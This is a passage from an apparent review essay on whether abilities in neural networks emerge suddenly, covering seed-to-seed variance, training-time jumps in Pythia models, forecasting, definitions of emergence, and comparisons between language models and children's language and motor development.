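A single run at each model size can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success is 40% at one size and 60% at the next size up. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse.

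In the addition experiment, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common score jumped. However, highly successful runs appeared abruptly between two and three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity that the task requires. There was a real threshold in size, but it was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

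On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the initial drop came entirely from a lower chance of success.

To check whether the scoring method had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with each answer's highest loss on any single piece, averaged over the test. This measure changes continuously with the network's probabilities, and the runs still formed two clusters.

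Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so their next experiment used Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution of losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or better. With a 1.5-billion-weight version, all the runs reached that level at 10%.

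Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the runs near zero were failing to give valid answers. Much of the gap between the clusters therefore came from whether a run had learned the multiple-choice format. The runs also shared nearly all their pretrained weights. The experiment is good evidence that chance can determine whether a model learns a format, but weaker evidence about how much full training runs differ in knowledge or reasoning.

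The grammar experiment separates the clusters more clearly. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both of two possible rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored zero.

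### What two clusters can mean

We would expect two clusters if training has two attractors, but differences in timing can also produce them. Suppose every run gains an ability over 1,000 steps, starting at a random point between steps 20,000 and 40,000. If the researchers stop all the runs at step 30,000, about half will have the ability, about half will lack it, and only 5% will be partway through gaining it. All the runs follow the same path, and those without the ability just need more training.

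Training the failing runs for longer would help distinguish these explanations. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks for up to 30,000 steps, until they had learned to add numbers of the lengths in the training data. The failing networks might still have learned to add longer numbers later, since networks can generalize long after they fit their training data, as in grokking. The grammar runs are better evidence of two lasting solutions, because the runs that scored zero were consistently applying the other rule after 600,000 steps. Only a recovery test could show that these solutions are attractors.

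Bimodal performance across seeds is good evidence that individual runs differ in kind, and that neither an average nor a single run describes them well. It does not show that ability changes discontinuously with model size, and in most of the addition results the chance of success changed gradually with size.

Many measurements show no such split. In the Qwen experiment, the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single peak. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia series, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. An ability that splits this way across seeds is easy to miss in a general measure of performance because it contributes little to the total.

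Sun and Wang, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard. They found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. As model size increased, performance changed gradually and sometimes fell. This is evidence against a universal number of weights at which abilities suddenly improve. But the models differed in their data and training, and combining their results can smooth out individual jumps, just as averaging children's vocabulary curves does.

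### Following ten seeds through training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at when each training run acquires an ability. They used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In one test, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. They recorded the first checkpoint at which the right answer was the model's most probable next token.

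Models of the same size acquired the ability at very different points in training, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never did, but all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Similar trends appeared for continuing numbered lists, repeating an earlier word and working out which person in a sentence receives something.

These results suggest how an ability that appears suddenly during training can also seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Pythia training stops at step 143,000. If larger models typically gain an ability before that step and small models would gain it only afterward, a comparison of finished models will show the ability appearing with size. The small models might still have learned it with longer training.

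The probability of the right answer itself stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jumps in time don't come from all-or-nothing scoring. It is harder to say how abrupt the rise was, because the checkpoints are far apart for most of training. Pythia has checkpoints at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. A thousand steps cover about 2 billion word pieces of text. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve over about 2.5 billion, so a change of that length would span little more than one gap between checkpoints.

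The method also assumes that a model never loses an ability after gaining it. Baherwani and colleagues tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarded the half that could not contain the onset, and repeated this on the remaining half, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. They report that the assumption held for their models, but it is worth checking for each new ability because infants' motor skills usually appeared and disappeared before becoming stable.

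To find out what had changed, the researchers took the last checkpoint before a jump and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The researchers had chosen these heads for their large effects on the same prompt, so a comparison with 16 other heads would make the result stronger.

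They used single prompts because performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, even within one model, so an average over many prompts would have risen more gradually than performance on any one of them. The prompts still relied partly on the same components. In models with 410 million weights, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance.

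Baherwani and colleagues reproduced the jumps in a small transformer that had to find three relevant digits among 16 for each digit it output. The loss fell in steps, and the step they examined closely came when two attention heads learned to attend to the relevant digits for one output digit. When they pushed the heads' attention towards the relevant digits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. On another task, longer inputs lengthened the plateau, but guiding attention in the same way removed it regardless of length.

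### Breakthroughs under a smooth total loss

A researcher who tests one ability at a time has to know in advance which abilities to test. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that looks for sudden changes without a list of skills:

1. Record the loss on each training example separately.
2. Find the directions in weight space along which the overall loss curves most.
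3. Split each change in an example's loss into the parts due to movement along each direction. Each part is roughly the slope in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
4. Group the examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

Splitting the loss can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the example's total loss stays flat even though the network has changed in two ways.

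They tested the method on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Grouping them by the split curves also separated the examples that require carrying a digit, a skill that was not visible in the ordinary curves. In a model of English, the groups also corresponded to recognisable skills.

The method is better at finding skills than at showing that they arrive suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and call it hidden if that point comes after the total loss has flattened. But every curve has such a point, even one that bends very gently. The formula needs a comparison with smooth growth, as did the early tests for a vocabulary spurt.

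### A small model that learns to spell

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a phase transition in a model with 3.6 million weights that learned to write Shakespeare-style text one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words. Word length, vocabulary and the numbers of correct and incorrect words shifted together, but the loss showed no transition.

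The count of correct words is open to the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues, although the paper presents these measures as immune to it because they are continuous and use no arbitrary cutoff. A word counts as correct only if every letter is correct. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 8% to 59%. A smooth loss together with a jump in correct words is therefore what we would expect if the scoring explanation were right.

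The paper shows that the change is visible on a linear axis of training steps, so a logarithmic axis did not create it. But because the paper studies a model of only one size, it can't show a phase transition in the strict sense. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) also describes emergent abilities as phase transitions during training, but the evidence supports this only in the loose sense.

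### Forecasting a gain

Early predictions about larger models were sometimes wrong. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the cause, and that a model that reads text in both directions might do better. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion weights, later succeeded without that change.

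Average performance has become easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between models' test scores and the number of bits they use to encode each character of text, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. That would account for about 90% of the variation. But a correlation across many models and tests doesn't show when one ability will appear in one model. The paper also describes fine-tuning small models on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and then extrapolating to larger models.

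*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts of particular abilities remain less reliable than forecasts of loss. One reason is that training after pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can greatly change its scores without changing the amount of pretraining computation. The paper therefore estimates a high level of performance that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, rather than the score of a particular model.

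The work on random seeds suggests that such forecasts should also include a probability of success. If half the runs score 5% and half score 95%, a forecast of 50% matches the average but is off by 45 points for every model. The best published rule that Howe used for comparison predicts that all 30 networks with identical settings will learn to copy at the same time, so it can't predict which will learn first. Howe's own alarm could, because it tracked a precursor of copying inside each network, but most abilities in the emergence debate have no known precursor.

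### Emergence without a jump

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that this debate has focused on the wrong evidence. They say that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a shorter description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows without following each molecule. This definition doesn't require an abrupt change.

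A jump isn't sufficient for emergence either. They give the example of a program that works only when its last component is in place. Performance rises suddenly when someone adds that component, but the program has not reorganised itself. They list five possible signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- a new organisation that appears as the system grows and allows a simpler description;
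- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that produces such an organisation;
- compressed internal representations that the system uses;
- a new set of basic elements from which it builds other representations;
- the use of abilities from one task to solve different ones.

They also doubt the comparison with boiling water. Temperature is a single number, whereas a larger language model usually differs from a smaller one in many ways, including its weights and training data. This objection applies to the comparisons that Wei and colleagues collected, but much less to the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who could change the number of layers or the data mixture alone.

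The shorter description in their definition plays much the same role as a collective variable in dynamic systems theory. Induction heads come fairly close to meeting the definition, since three numbers were enough to describe how one formed in a simplified transformer. A less certain case is a transformer that learned, without any increase in size, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal model of the board. Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible example of emergence, but note that another study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

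A sudden and unpredictable gain matters to someone who wants to know whether the next model will have a dangerous or useful ability, even if the gain doesn't meet this definition. But the definition requires the right kind of evidence for explaining the gain, because a curve of test scores can't show what changed inside the model. Berti and colleagues adopt the definition in their survey and report that most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed haven't been tested against it.

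## Children and language models compared directly

Few measurements apply to both toddlers and language models, but researchers can compare the order in which they learn things. If a model trained only on text learned words and grammar in the same order as children, that order might come from language itself, and psychologists would have less need to explain it by bodies or brains.

### First words

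Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared when children and language models acquire 611 words from a standard vocabulary checklist for parents. They defined a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it. For four models, they measured how well each one predicted the word at about 200 points in training. They counted a word as acquired once the model's loss on it had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level it reached.

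| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Appears in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four |
| Has more letters | Later | Earlier |
| More concrete | Earlier | No significant effect |

Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, but only about 1% in children. The 1% understates frequency's role, because children learn frequent grammatical words such as "if" late, which hides the effect of frequency among other words. But children still start with words like "mommy", "ball" and "yum", while all four models learned "a", "and" and "the" early and "yum" among the last.

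Some of these differences come from the training text. The models learned from books and Wikipedia, whose sentences were over three times as long as those in recordings of speech to children. Saying a word is also a different skill from predicting it. Chang and Bergen attribute the remaining differences to children's senses, movements and social contact. This is plausible, but a model trained on speech to children might have behaved more like a child.

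The comparison provides little evidence about sudden gains, because the children's curve for each word combines data from many children and can hide a jump in any one child's learning.

### Three grammatical skills

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of the language model GPT-2 from different random seeds and gave them 96 language tests every 100 training steps. Each test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. They compared the results with other researchers' recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months.

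Only three tests matched a skill in the children's data: simple sentences, questions, and relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw sang". The children learned them in that order, and so did 46 of the 48 models. Three skills can come in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶. But the models shared a design and a training text, and they tended to learn all the skills in a similar order (average correlation 0.74). If one model matches the children, most of the others will too, so the odds of a chance match are closer to one in six.

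The models may not have learned the hardest skill. The tests check whether the verb agrees with its subject. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can succeed by matching the verb to the nearest noun, but that shortcut fails in "the cat of the ladies is hungry". Where the shortcut fails, the models never scored above chance on relative clauses and barely reached chance on questions.

The skills also developed in parallel rather than one after another. On 95% of the tests that the models eventually passed, scores began to improve within the first 300 steps, but at different speeds. The scores therefore reached the pass mark at different times, and a researcher who recorded only those times would see separate stages.

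### Why a matching order is weak evidence

Simple sentences are more common than sentences with nested clauses and take fewer steps to put together. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could explain the order they found, and they did not separate the two effects.

Almost any learner that improves with exposure will learn common, simple things before rare, complicated ones. McMurray's simulated child, which only counts exposures, would do this, and so would the linear network that Saxe and colleagues used to model children's concepts. They would learn in the same order even though the simulated child acquires each item in a single step and the network follows a smooth curve. So when two learners share an order, we can't infer from it how either one makes its gains, let alone whether a stable state disappears.

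Items are more informative when frequency and difficulty predict different orders of learning, and so are experiments that change the frequencies. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes a study that trained models on different selections of German and found that complex constructions helped them learn grammar, while fragments helped them learn words. Changing the mix of sentences can evidently change what a model learns well, even when the model itself stays the same.

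### Babbling and sensitive periods

In a 2025 review of developmental interpretability, Kendiukhov makes the broader claim that language models go through phases of babbling, syntax and meaning, and have sensitive periods like those of children. For the phases, Kendiukhov names Chang and Bergen but cites a later paper, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023), which did not test any children.

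That paper followed five training runs of a model with 124 million weights. Before training, the model produced random word pieces. After 100 steps, 99.8% of its output was "the", commas and full stops, and after 1,000 steps 86.5% of its texts contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 it mostly wrote coherent sentences. Its predictions first resembled the frequencies of single pieces, then of pairs, then of sequences of three, four and five.

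"Babbling" is a poor name for the start of this process. Kendiukhov describes the phase as random and highly variable, but the output was random only before training and became extremely repetitive almost as soon as training began. Babbling infants, unlike the model, also practise moving their mouths and hear the results. Chang and colleagues did not find a phase of syntax followed by one of meaning, although they cite other work in which models learned grammatical rules before facts about the world.

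Kendiukhov also relies on a study in which researchers asked trained models to write like children of different ages. The models used more complex language when asked to imitate older children. This is evidence that a trained model can imitate a two-year-old, but not evidence about how the model learned.

The 2023 paper is better evidence of sudden change. The loss on individual word pieces often rose or fell abruptly, and at similar times in all five runs, although each run used the same kind of text in a different random order. Particular training examples therefore can't explain the timing. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after others, which fits the experiments with clamped parts of induction heads. However, they used a logarithmic scale for training steps, which makes the late changes look more abrupt than they were.

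Kendiukhov cites a 1997 article on language development as evidence for sensitive periods in models. The article appeared long before large language models, so at most it supports the claim about humans.

### Starting a second language late

A critical period is a stage of development when a learner can acquire something that is much harder to acquire later. People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language, but a study of Korean-born people adopted in France as children found that they no longer recognised Korean, even though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

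Psychologists disagree about whether the brain becomes less flexible on a biological timetable or because of learning. Language models have no biological timetable, so Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) used them in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* to test whether learning alone could reduce flexibility. They trained models on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million word pieces in each language. Some models learned both languages from the start, while others began the second after six passes through the text in the first.

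The late starters ended up about as good at the second language as the models that had learned both together, or better, but they forgot almost all of the first. Extending the first stage to 48 passes didn't prevent this.

The models behaved more like people only when the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first language:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty.

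With a larger penalty weight λ, the models kept more of the first language and learned less of the second. But the penalty is designed to do that, so this result can't explain why people become less flexible.

The comparison also favours the late starters, which could devote all their weights to the second language while the other models had to retain both languages. The researchers raised the learning rate again when training on the second language began, which is common practice. They acknowledge that this may have restored flexibility the models would otherwise have lost.

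Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no critical period in models trained on recordings of speech to children, with 82 to 107 hours in each language. The researchers introduced the second language at ten different points. When English was the second language, models that started it later generally distinguished its sounds as well as or better than those that started it earlier. When English came first, longer training on it led to more forgetting afterwards, the opposite of the human pattern.

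A model can retain more than its test scores show, though. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, imitated international adoption by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. When models switched from German to French, their German accuracy soon fell to 25.9%, about what they scored when the audio was scrambled. But when they trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on German. Most of the retained information was in the lowest layers, and replacing those layers removed much of the advantage. The learning rate did not fall late in training, so a gradual freezing of the weights cannot explain the result.

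Plantinga and colleagues argue that the lowest layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them. This is good evidence that early training leaves a lasting trace, but not that there is a critical period. Early training on German did not make the models worse at learning French, since they came within 0.1 percentage points of models trained only on French.

These language and speech models show no clear critical period, unlike the vision networks trained on blurred pictures, so critical periods aren't an inevitable result of learning. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, have started to compare the internal activity of small models that learn a second language with and without the penalty. They call their findings preliminary because they ran each condition only once.

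### Child-sized training data

Most of these text models learned from far more language than a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023 and limits models to 10 million or 100 million words. Chang and Bergen cite an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would hear 10 million words in about two years and 100 million in about 21 years. Models can go through the text up to ten times, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 challenge ranked models' performance on language tasks separately from their likeness to humans.

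The number of words is also the easiest part of a child's language experience to match. Only 39% of the text in the first challenge was meant to resemble children's experience, and the organisers later raised this to 70%. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) notes that tests of child-scale models have focused on grammar and general language tasks and left out how a learner works out what a word refers to. To work this out, a child can use cues such as a pointing finger or the toy in its own hand.

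### Skills that change what a child experiences

In *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences Relate to Sitting and Walking*, Franchak, Rousey and Wang used motion sensors sewn into leggings to record 67 infants at home for a total of 781 hours. Among infants aged 11 to 14 months, those who could walk spent 35% of their waking time upright, compared with 22% for those who couldn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age. Among infants aged 4 to 7 months, those who couldn't yet sit spent 47% of the time on their backs or sides, compared with 19% for those who could.

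An infant's position affects what it sees and its chances to handle objects. The study did not record what the infants saw, and it can't establish that walking caused the extra time upright, since caregivers also decide when to put a baby in a high chair. But the finding fits dynamic systems theory's claim that a new skill changes the experience that the next one develops from.

A small invented model illustrates why this matters for sudden gains. Let s be a child's skill, which grows with practice and fades without it. Suppose children practise more as they get better, and caregivers add a fixed amount of practice c:

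ds/dt = s²/(0.16 + s²) − s + c.

When c is 0, the skill can stay at 0 or at 0.8. A child who starts just below 0.2 loses the skill, and one who starts just above it improves. If caregivers gradually raise c, the lower level rises to about 0.09. At c ≈ 0.042 that level disappears, and the skill climbs to about 0.87. If caregivers then stop helping, the skill falls only to 0.8. The loop between skill and practice causes both the jump and the failure to return to 0, which is called hysteresis.

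Ordinary pretraining has no such loop, because developers fix the stream of text in advance and the model's mistakes don't change the text it sees next. A network can have two stable states for other reasons, as Ersoy and Wiesner's did, but not because its behaviour changes its data.

### Objectives and schedules

A child has no stated objective comparable to a network's loss. *A Formal Descriptive Language for Learning Dynamics* (Nakata, 2025) describes human learning without assuming that it optimises anything. The framework comes with no data, so it is evidence only that such a description is possible.

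A language model can lose and regain individual skills during training, as infants do. This is possible even in idealised training, where the total loss can never rise, because the loss on one example can rise while the total falls. Chang and colleagues found about 250 cases in which a model learned to predict a word piece, suddenly got much worse at it and then recovered.

The learning rate is a clearer difference. Developers usually set its schedule before training starts, while a child's flexibility may depend on both maturation and experience. The schedule itself can also produce gains. When Plantinga and colleagues added a final pass through the data with a falling learning rate, the German word error rate dropped from 6.17% to 5.34%. When a network suddenly improves, it is therefore worth checking whether the learning rate changed at the same time.

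### Learning from one's own actions

Reinforcement learning makes a network's experience more like a child's, because the network's actions affect what it encounters next, as they did for Elliott and colleagues' simulated mouse. When a language model learns from rewards for its own answers, its current skill determines how much useful practice it gets. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of receiving no reward in 100 attempts, while one that solves it once in ten will receive about ten rewards. This resembles the loop between skill and practice in the invented model and could make gains more sudden.

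The other differences mostly remain. The reward is still a stated objective, and developers still set the learning rate and usually choose the problems. The network has no body that grows heavier or stronger while it learns.

There is also little evidence so far that interaction makes language models learn more like children. The BabyLM Challenge has added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. But *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make such a model communicative.
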